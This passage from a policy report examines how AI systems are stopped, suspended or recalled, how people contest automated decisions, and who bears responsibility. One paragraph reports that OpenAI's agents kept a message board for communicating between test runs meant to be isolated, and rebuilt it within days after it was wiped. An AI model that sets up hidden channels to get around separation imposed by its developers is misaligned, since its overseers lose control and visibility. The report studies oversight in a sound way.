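| Cloud provider | Can cut off a customer's computing power | Contract, or a legal order | The same system at another provider |
| Product regulator | Usually none | Statute or permit | The system outside the regulator's territory |
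| Data protection authority | Usually none | Privacy law | Uses that don't involve the personal data at issue |
| Court | None | Injunction or judgment | Anything outside the case |

Regulators and courts depend on a company to carry out their orders. The developer can usually act fastest and most widely, but it also loses the most money by stopping. A deployer may depend on the system too much to stop using it. For example, a benefits office that has dismissed its claims assessors can't quickly return to assessing claims by hand.

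The technical ability to stop an AI system is sometimes weaker than it looks. During the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents used a message board to communicate between test runs that the company meant to keep separate. OpenAI rebuilt the service and wiped the board. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on the UN scientific panel's brief, the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

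An organisation also can't stop a system it doesn't know about. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82 percent of organisations found unapproved AI agents running. They treat the figure as rough, since a vendor of control tools paid for the survey. They propose a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date. An agent stops on that date unless someone renews it, even if everyone has forgotten about it.

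### Why nobody can recall released weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can later remove the files from its website and ask other sites to do the same, but it cannot delete or update the copies people have already made, or prevent someone from training away the safety features. A developer whose model weights are stolen is in much the same position.

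A downloaded AI model is harder to recall than a car. Car recalls work because manufacturers can trace most of the cars they sold and most owners want the repair. No register lists who has a copy of a downloaded model, and some users, such as those writing malware with it, would not cooperate with a recall.

Publishing weights lets researchers study the model without asking permission, and a hospital that runs its own copy does not have to worry that the developer will withdraw it. But any safety check that might prevent publication has to happen beforehand. Afterwards, authorities can still act against particular users or websites, which may limit the damage but does not remove the model.

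### The timing condition

Even a complete stop is useless if it comes too late. A stop prevents a harm only if:

*time to detect the fault + time to decide + time to carry out the stop < time until the harm is irreversible*

The three stages on the left happen one after another. Their total and the deadline on the right are both measured from when the fault begins. An organisation with an excellent off switch can still fail this condition if it takes months to notice a problem or weeks to find someone willing to make the decision.

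A hypothetical service is used 500,000 times a week and has a fault that seriously injures someone in one use out of 100,000. Testers who tried it 10,000 times before release would miss the fault about 90 percent of the time. After release, the fault would injure five people a week on average.

Suppose one in five of them complains, and the company investigates after three similar complaints. Managers then take two weeks to decide what to do, and engineers take another week to do it.

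| Stage | Weeks | People injured during the stage | Total injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Deciding to stop | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| Carrying out the stop | 1 | 5 | 30 |

Each week of delay at any stage leads to five more injuries. The company could prevent about nine injuries by deciding in a day instead of two weeks. It could prevent about ten by investigating the first complaint instead of waiting for the third, but it would then investigate many complaints with other causes.

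In this example, the stop comes too late for the first 30 people but protects everyone after them. If the fault had only overcharged customers, the company could have refunded all 30, and the delay would have mattered much less. Other harms have a single deadline for everyone. For example, once an attacker has published a hospital's patient records, shutting down the AI system that let the attacker in does not make the records private again.

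Companies can decide faster if they choose the trigger for a shutdown in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to argue about it during a crash. An AI company could similarly agree to suspend a feature after a certain number of confirmed injuries. People would still have to judge harms that nobody expected.

Stopping a system can also cause harm. If the hypothetical service prevented eight serious injuries a week while causing five, shutting it down would lead to three more serious injuries a week. Disabling only the faulty part would be better, if the company could find it.

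### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways but let them keep operating on city streets.

Waymo's cars had already driven into active construction zones on 18 May, and the company paused freeway rides that month, as Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. The recall covered nearly 3,900 cars, according to Claims Journal (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past signs announcing closed ramps. In July the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle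 safety regulator, told the industry to deal with a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock on Interstate 280. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, and a video of the encounter spread widely.

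The California DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November. A DMV spokesman said the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering places where people were working. He said earlier restrictions and corrections had followed the May incidents (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, although the DMV has no authority outside California. The pause affected five of the company's 13 operating areas: Phoenix, Austin, Miami, Los Angeles County and the San Francisco Bay Area (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

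Two federal recalls followed by 21 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for traffic directed by hand (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo can change the software remotely, so no one has to return a car. The company had already fixed the hand-signal problem when it filed the recall. It had no final fix for the closed lanes by 30 November, so for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

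City-street rides continued as normal. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) puts them at more than half a million a week. Waymo also said it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

The DMV acted quickly if measured from 5 November, taking six days, but took about 25 weeks if measured from 18 May. According to Rivers, the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, two days before the order. At half a million rides a week, those 11 incidents amount to roughly one for every 260,000 rides, including rides that never went near a freeway. Waymo says none of them caused a collision or injury, but nobody could have known in advance how many times a car could drive into a work zone before it hit a worker.

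The earlier stop failed mainly because it ended too soon. Waymo paused, changed its software and went back to freeways, and the same kind of mistake happened again. This time the DMV has given no date for reopening and requires Waymo to show first that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. An open-ended stop frustrates a company, but a fixed date would pressure officials to approve a fix that might not work.

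### What stopping Waymo would cost

By Waymo's own figures, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. If Waymo stopped its whole fleet and people drove the same miles, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles.

The company has an interest in these numbers, but outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars in four cities had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only the kinds of crashes people typically report to the police (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). The institute also said the federal system for monitoring these cars needs improvement.

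Neither result shows that the freeway ban was a mistake. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates on ordinary streets and excludes freeways, where driving is different. Crash statistics also leave out cars that drive through a work zone without hitting anyone, so Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be dangerous to road workers.

The DMV's partial stop therefore seems sensible. It ended the driving that worried officials and kept the driving with the best safety record. That was possible because the software could avoid freeways without losing its other abilities. General-purpose AI models are harder to restrict in this way. A developer can block requests about a subject, but people often find a way around the block, and blocking a model's ability to find security flaws would also hinder the people who repair them.

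### Orders to suspend, withdraw or delete

The DMV could act through a permit it had issued. Most AI systems don't need a permit, so authorities have had to use other laws.

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. The Garante used an emergency power, so it did not have to finish its investigation first.

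The order concerned Italians' data, and OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing it, so the company blocked access there the next day. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, including clearer information and a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI made enough of these changes to restore the service on 28 April.

The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million and ordered OpenAI to run a public information campaign. OpenAI challenged the fine in a Rome court, which suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The Garante's earlier temporary suspension had worked within a day, whereas the fine took almost two years. A court may later overrule an authority that acts fast, and the company may have no easy way to recover a month of lost business.

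Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can intervene because of a model's risks, even if the developer has handled personal data properly. Article 93 lets it require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. As the Act defines these terms for AI systems, withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, and recall means retrieving it from existing ones or disabling it. Both are technically simple for a model that runs on the developer's servers. If the model's weights have been published, the Commission could order the developer to stop distributing them but could not make a recall work.

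These powers are broader than the Garante's but probably slower to use, because the Commission normally has to gather evidence and hear the developer before it acts. The Act will also require developers of high-risk systems to include a stop button or something similar, but only from December 2027.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models as well as the data behind them. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up illegal profits. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and misled some of them about whether the feature was on. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the facial recognition models built with those photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete any models it had built with data collected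 illegally from children.

| | Italy, 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 93 | FTC deletion orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for acting | Breach of privacy law | Breach of the Act, or serious systemic risk | Unfair or deceptive practices, or breach of children's privacy law |
| Effect | Suspends data processing | Restricts, withdraws or recalls a model | Destroys models and data |
| Speed | Order ten days after the data leak | No withdrawal order so far | Everalbum's order came four years after it launched the feature |
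| Reversible? | Yes | Usually | Only by building the model again |

Deletion works more as a penalty than as a way to stop a system quickly. Everalbum had already had years to use its models. But the threat of deletion can discourage companies from collecting data unlawfully, because otherwise they could pay a fine and keep the product. Deletion would be a much harsher remedy for a frontier model, which might cost billions of dollars to replace even if only a small part of its training data was unlawful, so a court or agency might reasonably hesitate to order it.

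### Building, checking and stopping

In all these cases a public authority had the right to stop something. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that for the most advanced models, and especially for work inside an AI company, the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different groups, with nothing connecting them. Companies build the models and make the decisions. Outside evaluators can examine a model and warn about it but cannot stop it. Governments can regulate only within their borders, and investors mostly reward speed.

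They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier systems to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for the decision to go ahead?
2. Which outsider checks that decision, and what can the outsider do in case of disagreement?
3. What happens when AI systems help to build new ones faster than people can check them?

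An acceptable answer would include a named person, a date, a figure that others can measure, and a stop that the organisation has used or has tested in front of independent observers. If it has done neither, it should say so. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for this because an untested power may not exist in practice. A written policy might give a safety director the right to halt a model, but a drill might show that only two engineers know how to do it and neither is available.

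Testing would also let a company measure two of the times in the timing condition. It could start with a model that only its own staff use, and record how long it takes to reach the right person, get a decision and cut off every copy. A real stop is better evidence than a drill, because a drill cannot show whether managers would stop a product that earns millions of dollars a day. But a high number of stops is not necessarily a good sign, since a company that prevents problems early may need few of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more interested in how many decisions changed after someone objected.

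They also propose an independent supervisor inside each company, who would have an employee's access but would not report to the chief executive. The supervisor could halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The companies would pay for the supervisors through a common fund. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered outsiders some of this access, but not the power to stop anything.

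Finally, each company would publish two times for every new generation of model, the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release and the time an independent team takes to finish a review whose contents the team set in advance. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and one team needs four months to review each. After a year, the company will have built four models and the team will have reviewed only two. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog of unfinished checks "review debt".

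The clocks cannot show that a model is safe, because the length of a review does not determine its quality. A company might also start the building clock late or define the review so narrowly that it always finishes on time. Each company would therefore state in advance which checks it must complete before its next big step. This would make a missed check visible but would not by itself stop the next training run.

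The proposal has three stages, so that a company can start without waiting for its competitors. In the first, a company would publish its answers and clocks on its own. In the second, a contract among companies would give the supervisor the power to stop them, and in the third, a law would make that power permanent. The first stage would take little effort and would mostly show which companies have no good answers. The balance of control would change only with the second, which depends on companies agreeing to give the supervisor that power. Three of the four people who wrote the proposal disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they might benefit if companies adopted it.

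### Problems with giving someone a veto

A company has a strong incentive to influence a supervisor who can halt its products. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They mention the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after the US aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own aircraft. They propose that supervisors serve fixed terms, declare their interests and wait before taking a job at the company.

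A supervisor can also fail without being corrupt. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed in 2023. In such cases, outsiders find it difficult to tell whether a supervisor is being patient or timid. Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that someone can review them later.

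Governments might also try to take control of the veto and use it to punish a company they dislike. A short list of actions that the supervisor may halt gives some protection, because the supervisor could not stop a model for giving politically unwelcome answers. But a short list may leave out a danger that nobody foresaw.

Supervisors may instead stop too much, because people will blame them for a disaster they allowed but few will notice a medical discovery they delayed by six months. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They would have emergency stops expire soon unless an independent body extends them, give companies a quick appeal, and judge supervisors on the evidence they had at the time. The Waymo case suggests that partial stops also help, because a supervisor who can halt one risky use has less reason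 to halt everything.

Third, a stop may just move the activity elsewhere. When Italy lost access to ChatGPT, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools to bypass the block. Many people had apparently regained access to ChatGPT or found a substitute within days.

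How easily an activity can move depends on what it needs. A taxi company cannot serve San Francisco from Nevada, so a Californian permit is hard to evade. A frontier training run needs a huge data centre, which a company cannot move quickly, though it may be able to rent one abroad. Someone with a downloaded model may need only a few computers. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company facing a costly stop could leave the contract or move the work to another country. They want cloud providers, insurers, investors and customers to deal only with supervised companies, and the limits on training and release would take effect only once enough companies had signed. Such an agreement could restrain the companies that joined, but not a well-funded developer that refused to sign and had its own data centres.

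## How an affected person can learn of, challenge and correct a decision

Stopping a faulty AI system protects people from its future decisions but does not undo its past ones. Someone who has wrongly lost a benefit or been refused a loan has to find out that software played a part, get an explanation, complain or appeal, and reach a person with the power to change the result. The same mistake may have harmed other people without their knowledge, and somebody needs to correct their cases too.

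A dispute in Austria shows how long it can take to get an explanation of an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by a company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked the national data protection authority for information about the logic behind the assessment. The authority agreed, but the company challenged its decision, according to an Advocate General, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the EU. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law. The customer then went to another court to enforce that judgment, and this court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after the 2019 judgment.

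### Finding out that software was involved

The Austrian customer at least knew that a credit assessment was the problem. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked her too low for anyone to read her application, and if she doesn't, she has little reason to question the software.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions, and lets anyone ask an organisation whether it has made such a decision about them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most people find out by asking, which suggests the notices don't work very well. A company can put the notice in a long privacy policy, which a customer may accept without reading, months before the decision.

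Access requests work better for people who already suspect something is wrong and have help. Uber drivers, for example, have used them to defend their rights at work, as Turki (2026) notes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*.

US federal agencies no longer have a general instruction to notify people about AI. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces this change to the April 2025 replacement of a 2024 memorandum. The original directed agencies to notify people about AI, let them opt out, and offer human review and appeal. The replacement kept appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out.

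The federal government's latest inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, and agencies class 445 of them as "high-impact" (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Someone affected by one of these uses may be able to appeal the decision but not know that AI contributed to it. For example, she could spend the whole hearing proving her income when the mistake was in the software.

### A duty on an agency or a right for a person

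A rule that requires notice may not help a person who never receives it. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish an agency duty, which officials enforce through their own chain of command, from a right that an affected person can invoke. If a governor orders a benefits office to notify claimants and it fails to do so, the governor can reprimand the office, but a claimant can challenge the failure only if the order gives her a right to notice.

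Gaikwad and colleagues suggest asking four questions about any law, order or plan for AI:

1. Who does the AI affect?
2. What harm does the government track?
3. Where can a person complain?
4. Who has the authority to correct the decision?

A government can answer the questions about people and harm by keeping good records. To answer the other two, it needs a complaints process and officials with the power to change decisions.

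The study applied these questions to North Carolina, which published a statewide AI roadmap in July 2026. The researchers interviewed nine members of the council that wrote it, five before publication and four afterwards. They also analysed 49 documents from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina.

Duties that let the state see how AI is used took effect before any AI-specific right to challenge it. Since August 2025, a state framework has required agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems, monitor them and notify people they may affect. But by its own terms, the framework creates no enforceable right. In September 2025, an executive order added an AI oversight team in each cabinet agency.

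The researchers found only recommendations in the roadmap for how people could challenge or correct a decision. The roadmap recommends a public feedback mechanism by December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027, and staff in each agency to whom people can escalate concerns by December 2027. It assigns each recommendation an owner and a date, but for the state's own AI systems it names no law, budget line or contract clause that would turn any of these recommendations into a right.

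A North Carolina benefits claimant can appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing, then the courts, as she could before the state used AI. But Gaikwad and colleagues argue that the newer AI rules give her nothing she can invoke to learn that AI was involved or to have an AI error corrected.

Starting with an inventory makes some sense, because a governor can order one without the legislature and an existing office can maintain it. A right to sue requires a statute, and a complaints process requires staff. One council member said that the strategic roadmap contains recommendations, while the budget contains mandates.

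A less charitable explanation is that published inventories reassure people and reduce the pressure for anything stronger. Gaikwad and colleagues call this risk "legitimacy before protection", but say they have not shown that it happened. If, by the roadmap's deadlines, the feedback mechanism names an office with the power to fix a decision, the state was probably working in stages. If officials cite the roadmap as a reason to wait, the less charitable explanation will look more plausible.

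The study examined only one state in detail. The other 18 contributed one report each, which is too little to show whether they followed the same order. The researchers interviewed council members but no residents who had tried to challenge a decision.

An AI model, GPT-5.4, did much of the initial coding of the documents. Researchers checked the results, and their own coding of a random sample matched the model's 97 percent of the time. The main finding depends less on this coding than on the researchers' reading of the legal provisions. They could still have missed a right in a law outside their collection, and they name two recent North Carolina measures that might change the finding.

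### Getting a useful explanation

A person who knows about an automated decision can ask for an explanation, but the company she asks may say that it didn't make the decision. This happened to a German woman, known in court papers as OQ, after a lender refused her a loan. The credit agency SCHUFA told her the score it had given her and described its methods in broad terms. It would not reveal which factors it used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

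The GDPR guarantees "meaningful information about the logic involved" for decisions covered by its Article 22. These are decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If SCHUFA was right that the lender had made the decision, SCHUFA did not owe OQ this information. The lender might owe it to her but generally wouldn't have it.

The Court of Justice of the EU (2023) rejected SCHUFA's argument and ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank would almost always refuse a loan when the score was too low. The ruling matters beyond credit because many organisations buy scores from other companies, including scores for job applicants and tenants. But a company can still argue that its clients do not rely strongly on its scores, and the person scored usually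 cannot check this.

The Austrian ruling also set out what an explanation must contain. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's summary in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. It could, for example, explain how different the data would have needed to be to change the result. Providing the algorithm is not enough, since few people could make sense of it.

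A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country cannot adopt a rule that trade secrets always take priority. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

How good an explanation can be also depends on the technology. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types, from rules that programmers write by hand to AI agents. With handwritten rules, an official can in principle find the one that decided a case, although thousands of interacting rules may be too many for anyone to follow. When even experts cannot interpret a model, the available explanations are often approximations produced afterwards, which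 may sound convincing but be wrong about what caused the result.

An accurate explanation of a decision can leave out how the rule behind it affects other people. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone who has been continuously unemployed for more than six months. A woman returning from maternity leave could learn exactly why she was refused without learning that the rule excludes many other women in her position.

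### The right to contest a decision

The Court of Justice confirmed in OQ's case that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions in principle, so a decision can be unlawful even if the affected person has not objected. Article 22 allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

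She can also complain to a data protection authority and ask a court to review its decision. This helped OQ, whose complaint the regulator in the German state of Hesse rejected in June 2020, 20 months after she made it. The Court of Justice held that a court can fully review such a rejection, not just check whether the regulator handled the complaint properly. But the ruling came more than five years after she first complained, and many people would have given up by then.

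The largest gap in Article 22 of the GDPR is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an official takes the final decision after seriously considering the case, the article does not apply, even if an AI system had a lot of influence. Article 86 of the EU AI Act should help in some of these cases. It lets a person who believes a significant decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and the role that a high-risk AI system played in it.

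It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The high-risk duties that the EU postponed to December 2027 or later are in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a note by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Those sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the duty to tell people about its use.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But a deployer could reasonably argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. People probably can't rely on this right before December 2027.

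Article 85 of the AI Act, which has applied since August, lets anyone report a breach to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle complainants to a ruling on their own cases. A complaint under Article 85 is therefore a weaker remedy than one under the GDPR, and its main use is to inform the authority.

Colorado's approach falls between an agency duty and a right that people can enforce in court. In May 2026 the state replaced its AI Act with a law that, from January 2027, will give consumers notice, correction and human review when companies use automated systems for important decisions. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. If a company ignores a request for review, the consumer must rely on the attorney general to act.

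| Rule | What it offers an affected person | Who can enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Explanation, human review and a chance to contest solely automated decisions | The person, through a regulator or court | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | A place to report breaches | National authorities | In force since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of a high-risk system's role | The person, by asking the deployer | Probably of little use until December 2027 |
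| US federal guidance | Appeal and human oversight, but no notice | The government itself | In effect since April 2025 |
| Colorado's replacement law | Notice, correction and human review | The attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| North Carolina's framework | Notice | The state government itself | In effect since August 2025 |

In February 2026 Britain moved away from the EU's approach and began generally allowing significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. The new rules may not help a Universal Credit claimant whom an AI model selects for review, because the government says its staff make all the decisions and could therefore argue that the model's selection is not a decision.

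The EU may weaken its own rules too. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, and Rijo says it tried to change the interpretation that Article 22 is a prohibition. The European Trade Union Institute argues, in a study reported by Turki, that the proposal would weaken every worker's data protection rights. National governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the present Article 22 remains in force until any change takes effect.

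### A reviewer who can change the result

A human review helps only if the reviewer might reach a different conclusion. EU data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over this requirement. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. Drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022. The fine also covered Uber's failure to give drivers enough information about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines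 Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Uber plans to appeal. In a news report carried by Euronext, the company said that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts in 2021 because of low ratings. A driver who loses her income without warning is no better off because few others did, though the fine may look excessive if Uber's figure is right.

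The two sides disagree about whether a human took part in the permanent deactivations. A driver would struggle to find out, because any review happened inside the company. This is a general weakness of Article 22. A company can avoid the article by adding a genuine reviewer to the decision, but the person affected can hardly tell a genuine reviewer from a token one.

Reviews often fail because of the reviewer's working conditions. A reviewer with 150 cases to check in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has three minutes for each. She may see the system's conclusion but not the evidence behind it, or she may have to justify herself to a manager whenever she disagrees with the system, but never when she agrees. Citron found that hearing officers tend to assume the computer is right, which suggests that even a formal hearing doesn't solve the problem.

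An organisation could publish how often its reviewers change a decision, but a low figure might mean either that the system is accurate or that nobody is really checking. It would learn more by adding some decisions it knows are wrong to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

The timing of human involvement also matters. North Carolina's roadmap says AI will not make final benefits decisions. An attentive official may prevent some mistakes that way, but claimants still need a way to challenge the ones the official misses.

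### What public registers add

Canada published its first federal register of government AI systems in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and concluded that the register offers "visibility without contestability".

The entries describe each system's purpose, users and developer, among other things. But Das and colleagues found that they rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's results or recognise its failures. Many do not mention any possibility of error, and about a quarter do not specify what data the system uses.

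One entry in the register covers a Canada Border Services Agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods, drawing on 28 banks of personal information. A traveller whom officers keep stopping could find the entry and suspect that the tool had flagged her. But she could not learn from any of the fields that Das and colleagues describe whether it had, or where to complain.

The criticism is fair for systems like this one, but it matters less for much of the register. About 86 percent of the systems are for internal use. Many help staff with tasks such as legal research or drafting, and some, such as translation tools, don't need an appeals process. Roughly 88 systems, about a fifth of the total, use personal information, so they would be a sensible place to start adding ways to complain. Das and colleagues studied only the register's entries. They did not examine the systems or interview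 the people who use them, and a department may have a good appeals process that its entry leaves out.

Another advantage of registers is that they last. The US government has required agencies to list their uses of AI since December 2020. It kept that rule even as it introduced and then dropped a requirement to notify individuals. Journalists and lawyers can use such a list to find systems worth investigating, even if few claimants read it.

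Gaikwad and colleagues suggest a fairly inexpensive improvement. Each entry would name the groups affected and explain how to appeal, and every complaint would include the identifier of the system involved. Officials could then see, for example, that 40 complaints from different towns all concerned the same software.

### One appeal or thousands

Individual appeals correct only a small share of the mistakes when a system errs on a large scale, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did for hundreds of thousands of people. In a hypothetical case, a system wrongly refuses benefits to 10,000 people. If half of them realise that something is wrong, a fifth of those appeal and 60 percent of the appeals succeed, only 600 people get their benefits back. Perfect reviewers would raise that number only to 1,000, because the other 9,000 people never appealed. Any appeals process loses people at each of these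 steps.

The people who drop out are also unlikely to be a random sample. People who are ill, read the language poorly or have just lost their homes will find it harder to appeal, and benefits systems serve many such people.

A collective complaint can include people who would not have complained alone. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority CNIL, the Uber case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. A driver who knows only that she has lost her account can compare her experience with other drivers' and help show that the company has a practice. The drivers can also share the cost of a lawyer.

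But the drivers waited six years for the fine, and Uber's appeal will prolong the case. The money goes to the Dutch state, so drivers who want damages need a separate claim. A group case also can't easily deal with facts that differ from person to person. Some drivers may have committed fraud, and someone would have to examine each account to find out. A quick individual review is better for a driver who needs to work this week, especially if she can keep her account until it finishes.

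OQ and the Austrian phone customer each acted alone, but their cases changed what companies across the EU must tell people. Most appeals don't have such a wide effect, and even a landmark ruling doesn't make anyone reopen old decisions.

A better arrangement would keep individual appeals and require the agency to look further whenever one succeeds. If the claimant won because a clerk had mistyped her income, the agency could stop there. If she won because the software had applied the wrong rule, the agency would have to find every other case decided under that rule, correct those decisions and tell the people affected. It would therefore need to record which version of the software handled each case. Colorado's benefits system, in Citron's study, did not keep such a record.

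Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier", which is close to the necessary record. It would document the purpose, tests, monitoring and versions of each AI system that an agency uses. The agency would have to go through a formal process before making an update that in effect changed the rule a system applied. One evaluation of the whole system could also be used in many cases.

Caputo also proposes that judges defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI. This could save courts a great deal of time, but it could hurt a claimant with an unusual case. Even if an audit showed that a system was right 99 percent of the time, her appeal would still depend on whether her case was among the 1 percent it got wrong.

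## Who is responsible when many parties contribute to a harm

If the claimant with the unusual case wins her appeal, the agency has to restore her benefits. The appeal usually won't settle who was responsible for the mistake. A company wrote the software, an official configured it, a manager bought it and a caseworker trusted it, and each of them can blame the others.

### What responsibility can mean

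People are causally responsible for a harm if something they did helped to bring it about. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame for it, and legally responsible if the law can punish them or make them pay. People are often responsible in one of these senses but not another. A technician who installs a faulty update exactly as instructed helps to cause the harm but probably deserves no blame. An employer generally has to pay for injuries that its staff negligently cause at work, even if it trained and supervised them well. A developer that skips its safety tests deserves some blame even if nobody is harmed.

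Blaming someone for a harm is also different from giving someone the duty to repair it. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents may pay for it without having done anything wrong. A benefits office could likewise repay a claimant right away and investigate who was at fault afterwards. If its managers think that paying means admitting fault, they have a reason to delay, and the claimant has to wait for an inquiry whose result makes no difference to her.

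### Many hands, and possibly none

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials shape a government policy that it can be hard to blame any of them for the result. Thompson thought individual officials could still deserve blame for what they personally contributed. He rejected both blaming whoever is in charge and blaming everyone collectively.

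In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers. Teams write software, often with components from other organisations, so perhaps no single person can account for all of it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) note in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that she also criticised software companies for claiming strong property rights over their programs while disclaiming liability for the damage those programs did.

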